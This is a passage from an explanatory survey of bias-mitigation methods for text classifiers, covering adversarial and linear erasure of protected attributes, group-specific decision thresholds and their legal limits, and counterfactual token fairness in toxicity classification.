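In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what the attackers had actually learned. The gender and age data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so an attacker could learn the habits of those particular people.

Barrett and colleagues trained attackers on the original data and tested them on texts from other sources. After debiasing, the gender attacker was right 53.7% of the time on held-out tweets from the original collection, 52.6% on tweets from 100 newly chosen authors, 50.7% on another Twitter dataset and about 49% on hotel reviews. Even without debiasing, its accuracy fell from 56.8% on the original collection to 50.9% on the 100 new authors. They concluded that the leakage consisted mostly of patterns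 specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about other people.

This is a good reason to test attackers on new authors, but it doesn't show that adversarial debiasing works. An attacker trained on one set of texts may fail on another because the clues differ, and a new attacker trained on the second set might still find some. Barrett and colleagues also did not retest ethnicity, where the original leakage was strongest.

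### Several adversaries that learn different things

A single adversary may find one set of clues and miss the rest. Adding more doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to learn the same clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that grows when two adversaries encode the representation in similar ways. They tested it on the skewed Moji tweets, with these average results over ten runs:

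| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Leakage from representation | Leakage from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Leakage here is how accurately a linear classifier predicts the author's dialect group. The diverse adversaries cut the TPR gap by almost three quarters, and their results varied less between runs than those of a single adversary. The model's accuracy rose because the test set was balanced, so relying on dialect no longer helped.

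Yet the representation revealed dialect almost as clearly as before. But less of this information reached the output. A representation contains hundreds of numbers, and the final layer can give little weight to the ones that encode dialect. The method failed at its stated aim of hiding the attribute, but it made the decisions much fairer.

### Erasing a direction from the representation

Linear erasure avoids the contest between networks. The developer takes a finished encoder, finds the directions in which the groups' representations differ, and removes them. If x is a representation and w is a direction of length 1, the projection is:

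x′ = x − (w · x)w = (I − wwᵀ)x

The term w · x measures how far x extends in the direction w. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a representation unchanged. To remove several perpendicular directions at once, the developer makes them the columns of a matrix U and computes x′ = (I − UUᵀ)x.

Existing methods differ mainly in how they find the directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute. It uses the probe's weights as w, removes that direction, trains a new probe on the result, and repeats. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL), which needs no probe. SAL calculates how each number in the representation varies with the attribute, then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that vary with it most. For biographies encoded with BERT, finding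 the projection took 0.35 seconds with SAL and 35 minutes with INLP.

LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) also uses a direct formula instead of repeated training. It gives the groups the same average representation while changing the representations as little as possible.

Equal averages guarantee protection only against linear classifiers. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, so its average score must be the same for both groups. With the usual loss functions, it can then predict gender no better than if it gave everyone the same score.

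A nonlinear classifier can still predict gender after erasure. Suppose the men's representations are now (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the women's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), but multiplying the two numbers in each representation gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman.

Shao and colleagues found the same problem in practice with word embeddings, which represent single words as lists of numbers. After they removed two directions, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting a word's gender association fell from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict it even with 30 directions removed. A nonlinear version of SAL fixed this for the types of classifier it was built for, but it is much slower, and another type of classifier might still recover the attribute.

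The guarantee also applies only to the representations for which the developer calculated the projection. If the encoder is trained further, its representations change and the old projection may no longer remove the right directions. Even if the encoder stays fixed, the developer usually has to retrain the final layer, because a classifier trained on the original representations can perform poorly on the projected ones, as Shao and colleagues found.

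On Bias in Bios with BERT's representations, SAL reduced the TPR gap from 21 to 9 points, while accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. INLP reduced the gap to 6 points, but accuracy fell to 69%. On tweets with the same 80-to-20 skew as Moji, INLP reduced the gap from 40 points to 1, but accuracy fell from 72% to 52%. The gap was so small because the classifier was nearly guessing, so it performed about equally badly for both groups.

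### When erasure removes the wrong direction

INLP loses accuracy partly because its probes also use features that correlate with the protected attribute. In a dataset where most surgeons are men, signs that someone is a surgeon help predict that the person is a man. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may use such signs even when the gender information alone would let it classify everyone correctly.

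Suppose, for example, that a representation has two numbers. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. The task classifier predicts "surgeon" when the first number is positive, so at first it is perfectly accurate and doesn't use gender.

| Person | Original | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
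| Male surgeon | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (0.32, −0.24) |

Removing the pure gender direction, (0, 1), works perfectly. The direction (0.6, 0.8) belongs to a probe that also uses signs of surgery as evidence that someone is male. Removing this direction makes the task classifier label the male surgeon as a nurse and the female nurse as a surgeon. The probe's accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because the probe classifies all four people's gender correctly.

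Gender is still visible, since the first number is now negative for both men and positive for both women. INLP would therefore train another probe and remove the remaining direction, leaving (0, 0) for everyone. Real representations have many more dimensions, so the damage takes longer to build up. SAL doesn't use a probe, but it has a related problem because occupational content varies with gender whenever men and women have different occupations.

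Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained not to use the protected attribute. A good removal method should not change such a classifier. But on two sets of tweets, one with gender as the protected attribute and the other with ethnicity, repeated INLP reduced accuracy to below 60% when the task and the attribute were correlated. Stopping early was not a safe solution either. On an artificial dataset, where the researchers could change the unwanted feature directly, the classifier relied on that feature more when accuracy began to fall than it had at the start.

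Adversarial training also did badly in their experiments, where it did not significantly reduce reliance on the protected attribute in either set of tweets. This conflicts with the large improvement in Han and colleagues' experiment, though the two groups measured different things and used different encoders.

Kumar and colleagues propose measuring a classifier's accuracy on people who break the pattern in the training data, such as female surgeons and male nurses, instead of measuring leakage. If the classifier is right about 60% of them, and one trained without the misleading pattern is right about 75%, the score is |1 − 0.60/0.75| = 0.20. A score of zero means that the two classifiers are equally accurate on these people.

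### Does less leakage mean fairer decisions?

Elazar and Goldberg proved that, in their balanced data, a classifier would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds if no attacker could predict the protected attribute from its representations better than chance. The case for reducing leakage rests on this proof, but it covers only complete removal and doesn't show how much fairness a partial reduction brings.

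Complete removal may not even be desirable when the groups differ in the outcome being predicted. In the earlier pool of job candidates, surgeons were more common among the men, so a representation that identified every surgeon would also reveal something about gender. Removing all information about gender would enforce demographic parity, which would rule out a perfect classifier.

*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the link between leakage and fairness by comparing eight approaches on Moji and Bias in Bios. Five of the approaches appear below. Leakage is the accuracy of a nonlinear attacker, and the TPR gap is in percentage points.

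| Method | Moji leakage | Moji TPR gap | Bios leakage | Bios TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Contrastive training | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Attribute added to the representation | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |

Contrastive training, the researchers' own method, groups texts by task label and mixes texts from different demographic groups. It removed the most information about the attribute on both datasets, yet on Bias in Bios it left the TPR gap slightly larger than it was with no correction. The method in the last row instead gives the model the protected attribute and trains it on balanced data. Its leakage is 100% by design, but its gaps were among the smallest, and it had the highest accuracy on both datasets.

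Across all the methods, the correlation between fairer representations and fairer decisions was 0.072 on Moji and −0.222 on Bias in Bios. The exact values mean little because they come from only a handful of methods. The individual cases are stronger evidence, because they show that a model's representations can fully reveal the protected attribute while the gap between groups stays small, or reveal much less of it while the gap is large.

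*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) also reports that how easily a protected attribute can be decoded is largely unrelated to fairness in use. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared bias measures across 19 language models and found that measures taken on the models themselves did not necessarily correlate with measures taken in applications.

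INLP's results also depend heavily on the set-up, so a developer can't assume that a published result will carry over. On tweets with the same skew, INLP left a TPR gap of 25 points in Han and colleagues' experiment, 14 in Shen and colleagues', and 1 in that of Shao and colleagues, whose classifier performed close to chance. The three groups trained their models differently and didn't calculate the gap in exactly the same way.

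### A penalty that changed explanations but not disparities

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) found that changing a model's representations can affect the model without making it fairer. The study used 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and a classifier based on LegalBERT, a language model for legal text. The classifier predicted which of ten articles of human rights law an applicant said a state had violated.

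The researchers based their penalty on the stereotype content model, a theory from psychology that people judge social groups mainly by warmth and competence. The penalty pushes apart the representations of words with opposite meanings on these two dimensions. The researchers did not try to erase gender or ethnicity. They trained the model with and without the penalty, using five random seeds, and compared the results.

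Disparity was the difference between groups in how often the model predicted a violation, averaged over the seven articles with enough cases. With the penalty, disparity rose from 0.149 to 0.156 for gender and fell from 0.119 to 0.117 for ethnicity. Before the experiment, the researchers said that only a reduction of at least 0.05 would matter in practice. No penalty strength came close to that, and a version that used pairs such as "man" and "woman" did not reduce the gender disparity either.

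The penalty made the model's explanations less faithful. The test used SHAP, which scores how much each word contributed to a prediction. The test kept the top 5% of words, masked the rest and measured how far the prediction moved. If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should move little. The average change rose from 0.128 to 0.170, and the explanations got worse for all five seeds. Pairing the words at random had almost the same effect, so the cause was the type of penalty and not the theory of stereotypes behind it.

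The fairness result depends on groups assigned by keyword search, because the judgments have no protected-attribute labels. The search put 931 of the 1,000 test documents in the protected group for gender, leaving only 69 for comparison. The ethnicity split of 136 to 864 is more useful, but a keyword can refer to a legal issue rather than the applicant. The study is limited evidence about attribute erasure, though it shows that developers can't treat a change in explanations as a sign that fairness has changed.

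### Erasure in large language models

Large language models make it harder to find the right directions. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 represents posts on a question-and-answer site. Information related to users' self-descriptions was spread over many directions, more than a single yes-or-no label could identify. Erasing directions found from the self-descriptions often worked at least as well as using recorded labels, for both older encoders and newer generative models.

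Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness Mediator* that earlier projection methods had little effect on what large models do. They instead train small networks to predict, from a model's internal activations, which social group the model will associate with a concept such as violence. While the model answers, they adjust the activations until the groups are about equally likely.

On a question-answering test for stereotypes, this reduced two bias scores by up to 84% and 80% on average. Preparation took about two minutes, compared with 15 hours for counterfactual data augmentation. However, the test measures stereotyped answers. A model that stops linking a religion with violence may still identify a smaller share of the qualified candidates from that religion than from others.

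### What the methods still achieve

Defenders can reply that perfect removal is the wrong standard. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, diverse adversaries left plenty of information about gender in the representation but had the smallest TPR gap on Bias in Bios. SAL more than halved the gap in its own test, with little loss of accuracy. Neither method requires a person's gender at decision time. Both are worth trying for a developer who has white-box access and protected-attribute labels for training, provided the developer judges them by accuracy and the TPR gap on new texts.

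Leakage can also matter when a company shares representations with others. The company may want to keep the writers' ethnicity private, and it can't know what the recipients will do with the data. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) proves that when part of a representation is correlated with a protected attribute, some later use of it could treat the groups differently. With two equally large groups and a correlation of 0.8, the groups' averages on that part are 0.8/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6 standard deviations apart. The proof describes a worst case, and a particular classifier may ignore that part altogether.

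Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers who want fair decisions from a single classifier work on its predictions instead of its representation. A requirement such as equal true positive rates across groups is easier to define than the removal of gender from a representation made of hundreds of numbers, and developers can check directly whether the classifier meets it.

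## What can changing the decision threshold fix, and what does it need to know?

Many classifiers turn a text into a score and compare the score with a threshold. For example, a classifier may give each biography a score between 0 and 1 for "surgeon" and label the person a surgeon if the score is at least 0.5. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues gives each group its own threshold, which can close a TPR gap with very little computation. But the method needs to know each person's group at decision time. For text, the group is often unknown, and in hiring the law may forbid using it this way.

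### Separate thresholds for men and women

In the surgeon example, the classifier recognises 64 of the 80 men and 12 of the 20 women at a threshold of 0.5. If four of the eight missed women score between 0.4 and 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.4 for women raises their TPR to 16/20 = 0.80, the same as the men's.

The lower threshold also lets in more women who are not surgeons. Suppose the test set contains 100 men and 100 women from other occupations:

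| | Men, threshold 0.5 | Women, threshold 0.5 | Women, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons recognised | 64 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Others wrongly labelled surgeons | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Total errors | 19 | 11 | 13 |

The change corrects four errors and adds six, so meeting equal opportunity results in two more errors overall. The classifier still fails equalised odds, because the false positive rate is now 9% for women and 3% for men.

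The developer could also close the gap by raising the men's threshold until the classifier recognises only 48 of the 80 men, but that would miss 16 more surgeons and avoid at most three false positives. Hardt and colleagues' method searches for the pair of thresholds with the lowest weighted total of errors, and the developer chooses the weight for each type of error. Hardt and colleagues argue that their criterion moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. Here, the recruiter reads six more unsuitable biographies but no longer overlooks four qualified women.

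A sample of 20 women is too small to choose a threshold reliably. A true positive rate of 0.80 measured on 20 people has a standard error of about 0.09, so a threshold that closes the gap in the sample may leave a large gap among new applicants.

Scores are much more useful here than yes-or-no answers. With only yes-or-no answers, the developer could only change some of them at random. Reversing half of the women's rejections would recover about four surgeons but wrongly accept about 48 other women. Rejecting a random quarter of the accepted men would cause fewer errors, equalising the TPRs at 0.60 but missing 16 more surgeons.

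### Why equalised odds can require random decisions

Each threshold gives a group a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same for the two groups. If the classifier distinguishes surgeons from non-surgeons better among men than among women, there may be no useful thresholds that achieve this. In that case, Hardt and colleagues equalise the rates by making some decisions at random.

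To match the women's rates of 80% and 9%, the developer could raise the men's threshold slightly, so that it recognises 63 of the 80 surgeons and wrongly accepts two of the 100 others. The developer then accepts a random 7% of the men below the threshold. On average, this adds about one surgeon and seven non-surgeons, for totals of 64 out of 80 and 9 out of 100. The men's TPR is unchanged from the start, but their false positives have tripled, and the change doesn't benefit any of the women.

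Hardt and colleagues think this gives a firm an incentive to improve the classifier for the group it serves worst, because that group limits its performance for everyone. But two men with identical biographies can now get different answers. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* acknowledges that people may see this as unfair, and suggests accepting a small remaining gap instead.

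### Problems with applying thresholds to text

For text, the most basic problem is that the person's group is usually unknown, as with most first-person résumés and tweets. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024), a comparison of fairness methods, notes that getting sensitive information about a person for every prediction is often infeasible.

When groups are defined by who is mentioned in a text, a text can belong to several groups or to none. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40% of the comments that mention men in the Civil Comments test data also mention women. If men and women have different thresholds, it is unclear which applies to such a comment. Giving every combination of groups its own threshold would face the same shortage of examples as reweighting.

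Tasks with many categories need more than one threshold per group. In Bias in Bios, the classifier chooses the highest of 28 occupation scores, so the developer has to adjust up to 28 scores for each gender. Each adjustment also affects predictions for the other occupations. Suppose a woman's biography scores 0.46 for "physician" and 0.42 for "surgeon". Adding 0.05 to all women's surgeon scores changes her prediction to "surgeon", which corrects an error if she is a surgeon but creates one if she is a physician.

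A threshold also works only while scores keep the same meaning. Xian and colleagues advise recalibrating a language model's scores on labelled examples from the task, because the task may differ from the model's training data and the wording of the prompt can change the scores. Changes in topic or dialect can cause the same problem. If a classifier gives harmless comments in African American English higher toxicity scores than other harmless comments, a threshold chosen on news comments will flag too many harmless comments on a site where that dialect is common.

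### An early test on toxicity classifiers

Baldini and colleagues believed they were the first to apply post-processing to a language task. They trained 14 language models, including BERT, to recognise toxic text in Civil Comments and in HateXplain, a set of about 19,000 social media posts. They compared texts that mention religion, race or gender with texts that don't. For each comparison, they calculated the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates, and reported the larger.

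The researchers tested Hardt and colleagues' method for yes-or-no predictions and the newer Fair Score Transformer, which changes the scores before applying a threshold. The table shows the newer method's results for BERT on Civil Comments, in percentage points. They fitted the correction to the broad topics and then checked its effect on the narrower groups.

| Group mentioned | Gap before | Gap after |
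|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 18 | 8 |
| Muslims | 20 | 11 |
| Jews | 6 | 6 |
| Any race | 10 | 9 |
| Any gender or sexual orientation | 10 | 5 |
| Women | 12 | 7 |
| LGBT people | 15 | 15 |

For religion, the method could halve the gap while reducing accuracy by only 2%. It ran in one or two minutes, while training the largest models took up to 24 hours. But the gap for race hardly changed, and correcting for gender and sexual orientation together did not improve results for comments about LGBT people.

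The results on HateXplain were worse. Hardt and colleagues' method substantially reduced the gap, but balanced accuracy, which counts toxic and harmless texts equally, sometimes fell by more than six points. The Fair Score Transformer's improvements sometimes disappeared on new data. Gaps also varied greatly between training runs. For one large model, the gap for religion ranged from 11 to 30 points when only the random seed changed, while balanced accuracy stayed at 79–80%. Researchers who compare single runs could easily mistake this variation for an effect of post-processing.

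Part of the difficulty was that most scores were close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 changes few decisions if few texts score between those values.

The test also avoided the hardest problem with text, because its groups were topics, which are visible in the comments. The results don't show that the method would work for groups of authors.

### Correcting a model that has lost the useful information

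Post-processing can use only the information that remains in the score. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case where this limit makes the corrected classifier no better than chance.

Suppose half the people in a pool are surgeons, 95% of the surgeons are men and 95% of the others are women. A clue in the text also shows correctly whether someone is a surgeon for 90% of people, equally often for men and women in the same occupation. A yes-or-no classifier makes the fewest errors by ignoring the clue and labelling all the men, and only the men, as surgeons, which is right 95% of the time. Its output then depends only on gender, so post-processing has to give everyone the same chance of a "yes" to satisfy equalised odds, and accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used only the clue would have been 90% accurate, with equal error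 rates for men and women.

A classifier that outputs accurate probabilities avoids this trap:

| Person | Probability of being a surgeon |
|---|---|
| Man, clue points to surgeon | 0.99 |
| Man, clue points elsewhere | 0.68 |
| Woman, clue points to surgeon | 0.32 |
| Woman, clue points elsewhere | 0.01 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women now give exactly the same decisions as the clue alone. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, the post-processed classifier is close to the best classifier that meets the fairness criterion.

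Woodworth and colleagues reply that developers can't learn the best possible scores from limited data. They also show that a model restricted to a few features may drop the clue even when it outputs scores. Similarly, a model trained on the skewed Moji tweets might learn to judge mood from dialect alone, and then no choice of thresholds could recover the mood. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend including fairness in training and using post-processing only to remove any unfairness that remains.

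In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether such cases arise in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, using ordinary training as well as pre-processing and in-processing methods. To compare the methods on equal terms, they first "unprocessed" each model by choosing the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to reach different levels of fairness. At every level, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other methods.

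This is strong evidence for tabular data, where standard models probably produce scores close to the best possible. Cruz and Hardt did not test text, leaving it to future work. Text classifiers usually output probabilities, so they are less likely to have the problem caused by yes-or-no outputs, but they can still learn a misleading pattern from skewed training data.

### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

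A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequencies, so that 45% of the people who score 0.45 are surgeons. If this holds for men and women separately, a recruiter can interpret a score without knowing the person's gender. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines whether such scores can also be equally accurate for both groups, meaning that male and female surgeons have the same average score, and so do male and female non-surgeons. It proves that this is possible only if prediction is perfect or the same share of men and women are surgeons.

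The result helped explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders showed that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, which is compatible with the critics' finding.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, use a formula that makes the conflict easy to see. If μ is the share of surgeons in a group, calibrated scores satisfy:

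1 − average score of surgeons = ((1 − μ)/μ) × average score of non-surgeons

In the earlier pool of 500 men and 500 women, μ is 0.16 for men and 0.04 for women, so the multiplier is 5.25 for men and 24 for women. If non-surgeons in both groups average 0.02, male surgeons average 1 − 5.25 × 0.02 = 0.895, while female surgeons average 1 − 24 × 0.02 = 0.52.

Pleiss and colleagues showed that a classifier can equalise one of the two averages and keep its scores calibrated, but only by discarding information about some members of the better-served group. Here, it would have to ignore the biographies of a random 51% of the men and give each of them a score of 0.16, the share of surgeons among all men. This would lower male surgeons' average score to 0.52. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method does better, and they expect most practitioners to object to this one.

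Group-specific thresholds avoid the theorem because they equalise the decisions without changing the scores. If the scores are calibrated, though, a man and a woman who both score 0.45 are equally likely to be surgeons, yet only the woman is accepted. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a suitably designed calibrated score can lead a rational decision maker to equal error rates without separate rules for each group. But this still requires changing some of the decisions that would be most accurate.

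### Using a predicted group instead of a known one

Attribute-blind post-processing replaces the known group with a probability inferred from the text. For demographic parity with two possible decisions, the method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework* sets the threshold for a text x as follows:

threshold(x) = P(woman | x) × women's threshold + P(man | x) × men's threshold

Suppose the method sets thresholds of 0.4 for women and 0.5 for men. If a biography is 70% likely to describe a woman, its threshold is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43. For equal opportunity, the adjustment instead depends on the probability that the person is both a woman and a surgeon. The method can also handle many classes and overlapping groups, and Xian and colleagues have extended it to closed language models.

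The method still requires protected-attribute labels to train the model that predicts the group. The predictions have to be right on average, though not for each person. Among biographies with similar scores and a predicted 70% probability of describing a woman, about 70% should describe women. If they don't, some of the gap may remain.

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) proved that not knowing the group also unavoidably increases errors, because the classifier has to predict the group from imperfect evidence. If the fairness requirement is too strict, the classifier may become practically useless. The difficult cases are texts with some clues to gender but no clear ones. If the biographies of male and female surgeons did not differ at all, a classifier that saw only the text would already have equal true positive rates for both.

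"Attribute-blind" is therefore a slightly misleading name. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026), which studies numerical predictions, explains that making the best fair prediction without being given the group implicitly requires inferring it. A surgeon gets a lower threshold if their biography resembles those of most women and a higher one if it resembles those of most men, regardless of the surgeon's own gender.

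### The law on different cut-offs

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which employment agencies ranked test takers only against others of the same race. If a hiring classifier counts as an employment-related test, the Act forbids setting its threshold at 0.4 for women and 0.5 for men. Hou and Zhang also cite the Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions as a reason to develop attribute-blind methods.

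British law raises a similar problem. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, explain that changing an outcome because of a protected attribute is unlawful under the Equality Act, except in special cases. They add that research on fairness methods rarely discusses this risk of positive discrimination.

The case for separate thresholds is strongest when scores are not calibrated. If women who score 0.45 are as likely to be surgeons as men who score 0.55, a common threshold treats equally qualified people differently, and a lower threshold for women corrects a measurement error. A developer can also argue that leaving a known TPR gap in place is itself a choice that harms qualified women.

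The case against separate thresholds is that each applicant is entitled to the same rule. A man who scores 0.45 can point to a woman with the same score who got an interview. If the scores are calibrated, the employer can't defend the decision by claiming that her score understated her chances. The American ban also has no general exception for correcting a biased test, so an employer with a good statistical argument could still lose in court. It is safer to fix or replace a test that measures women badly.

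Attribute-blind thresholds don't clearly solve the legal problem. They don't use recorded gender, but they vary with the predicted probability that someone is a woman, and Waller and colleagues count proxies as sensitive attributes. A court could decide that these thresholds still apply different cut-offs on the basis of sex.

An employer can instead lower the threshold for everyone, which doesn't require knowing applicants' gender at decision time and gives applicants with the same score the same decision. If a common threshold of 0.4 correctly identified 16 of the 20 women and 68 of the 80 men, the TPR gap would shrink from 20 points to 5, but both groups would have more false positives. Baldini and colleagues found that changing a shared threshold sometimes helped on Civil Comments but not on HateXplain.

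## Can a text have a version in which only the person's group is changed?

Counterfactual fairness concerns whether a particular woman would have got a different answer if she had been a man. Separate thresholds can equalise the rates for men and women, but they don't settle this question. Researchers can compute the counterfactual in a simple causal model but not for a real document, so they compare the document with an edited version, and the result depends on what they decided to edit.

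### How to compute a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if the following holds for every person with features x and group a, every prediction y and every other group a′:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the prediction after setting the group to a′ in the causal model. U stands for background factors that neither the group nor any other observed feature causes. Both sides condition on the same x and a because they concern the same person.

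The right-hand side takes three steps to compute:

1. Infer the background factors from what is known about the person.
2. Change the group.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group.

Suppose that group affects schooling and schooling affects how people write. A is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, S is years of schooling, and T is the number of specialist terms in a job application letter:

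S = 14 − 2A + U₁

T = 2S + U₂

An applicant from the disadvantaged group has 13 years of schooling and uses 30 specialist terms. The first step gives U₁ = 13 − 12 = 1 and U₂ = 30 − 26 = 4. The second step changes A from 1 to 0. The third gives S = 14 + 1 = 15 and T = 30 + 4 = 34. The applicant would have had two more years of schooling and used four more terms with the same background factors but a different group.

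A classifier that accepts letters with at least 32 terms rejects the real applicant and would accept the counterfactual one. It is unfair by this definition, even though the group isn't one of its inputs. Swapping identity words wouldn't reveal the problem if the letter contains none, because the swapped version would be identical and the classifier would reject it too.

A fair classifier could base its score on the background factors alone, for example 2U₁ + U₂, which is 6 in both worlds. To calculate this from the letter, the developer also needs the applicant's group, because 2U₁ + U₂ = T − 28 + 4A. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for a car insurer. In their example, aggressive drivers and members of one ethnic group both prefer red cars, but only aggressive driving causes accidents. A price based on colour alone is unfair, but a linear model that also uses ethnicity is fair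 because it isolates aggressive driving.

### Why the method fails for real documents

The calculation depends on knowing the equations. Kusner and colleagues demonstrated their method on a survey of 21,790 law students, using a model in which race, sex and a hidden factor called "knowledge" determine two admissions scores and the first-year grade. They had to assume that this model was true to test whether ordinary predictors were fair. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes this dependence explicit by defining fairness against the true model rather than the one a developer fits.

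A letter is much harder to model than three numbers. Its wording reflects the writer's education, past jobs, friends' advice and the time available, and nobody has equations that turn these into sentences. More data wouldn't fully solve this because, as Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, even when it includes experiments on every variable.

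Someone also has to decide which consequences of group membership should change. An editor of the biography of Nancy, the nurse from the earlier example, could change only her name and pronouns, or also the women's clinic where she volunteers. But men are less likely to become nurses, so a male Nancy might have had another career. In its basic form, the definition requires recomputing the career too. The correct occupation would then change, so it would be strange to require the same prediction.

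Kusner and colleagues accept a similar consequence for loans. If discrimination makes members of one group more likely to default, even a perfect prediction of default is not counterfactually fair. That standard may be reasonable for a lender that doesn't want to perpetuate discrimination, but it makes less sense for a program built only to recognise nurses.

### Swapping one identity word

Garg, Perot and colleagues set themselves a narrower task in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Their criterion, counterfactual token fairness, requires a classifier's score to stay almost the same when one identity word replaces another:

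|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the score for the original text, f(x′) is the score for a swapped version, and ε is the largest difference allowed. An ordinary toxicity classifier failed this test, rating "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = Σ prediction error + λ Σ average |g(x) − g(x′)|

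The logit g(x) is the score before it is converted to a probability p, and it equals ln(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities of 98% and 2% have logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8λ to the loss. The researchers used one randomly chosen swap per text at each step to save computation.

They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and measured fairness on comments from another forum. They used 35 of 50 identity terms in training and held out the other 15. In the table, the score gap is the average change in toxicity score when identity terms are swapped in short, non-toxic comments. The last two columns give the gaps in TPR and true negative rate (TNR) between comments that mention different groups. TNR is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier correctly labels as non-toxic.

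| Method | Score gap, training terms | Score gap, held-out terms | TPR gap | TNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| One marker for all identity terms | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

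Strong logit pairing almost eliminated the score gap for the terms used in training, but reduced it by only about a sixth for other terms. It also widened the gap in true positive rate (TPR). Weaker logit pairing improved all four measures and gave the smallest TPR gap, though other methods did better on the remaining three.

A classifier can give both versions of a sentence the same score and still be wrong about both. Replacing every identity term with the same marker gave the sentences about gay and straight people the same score of 61%, so a threshold of 50% would flag both. With strong logit pairing, both scored 14%, below the threshold.

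### When the answer should change

Changing the group named in a sentence should sometimes change the classifier's score. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier that must score both the same will either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark.

The researchers expected fewer of these pairs among non-toxic comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to those comments. This restriction didn't help much. The average score gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to represent the identity terms in nearly the same way wherever they appeared.

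They then examined the mistakes of the model with λ = 5. It missed 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected classifier had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. It also caught 20 comments that the uncorrected classifier had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterfactual. If the researcher's judgement is right, asymmetry explains about a third of the new misses.

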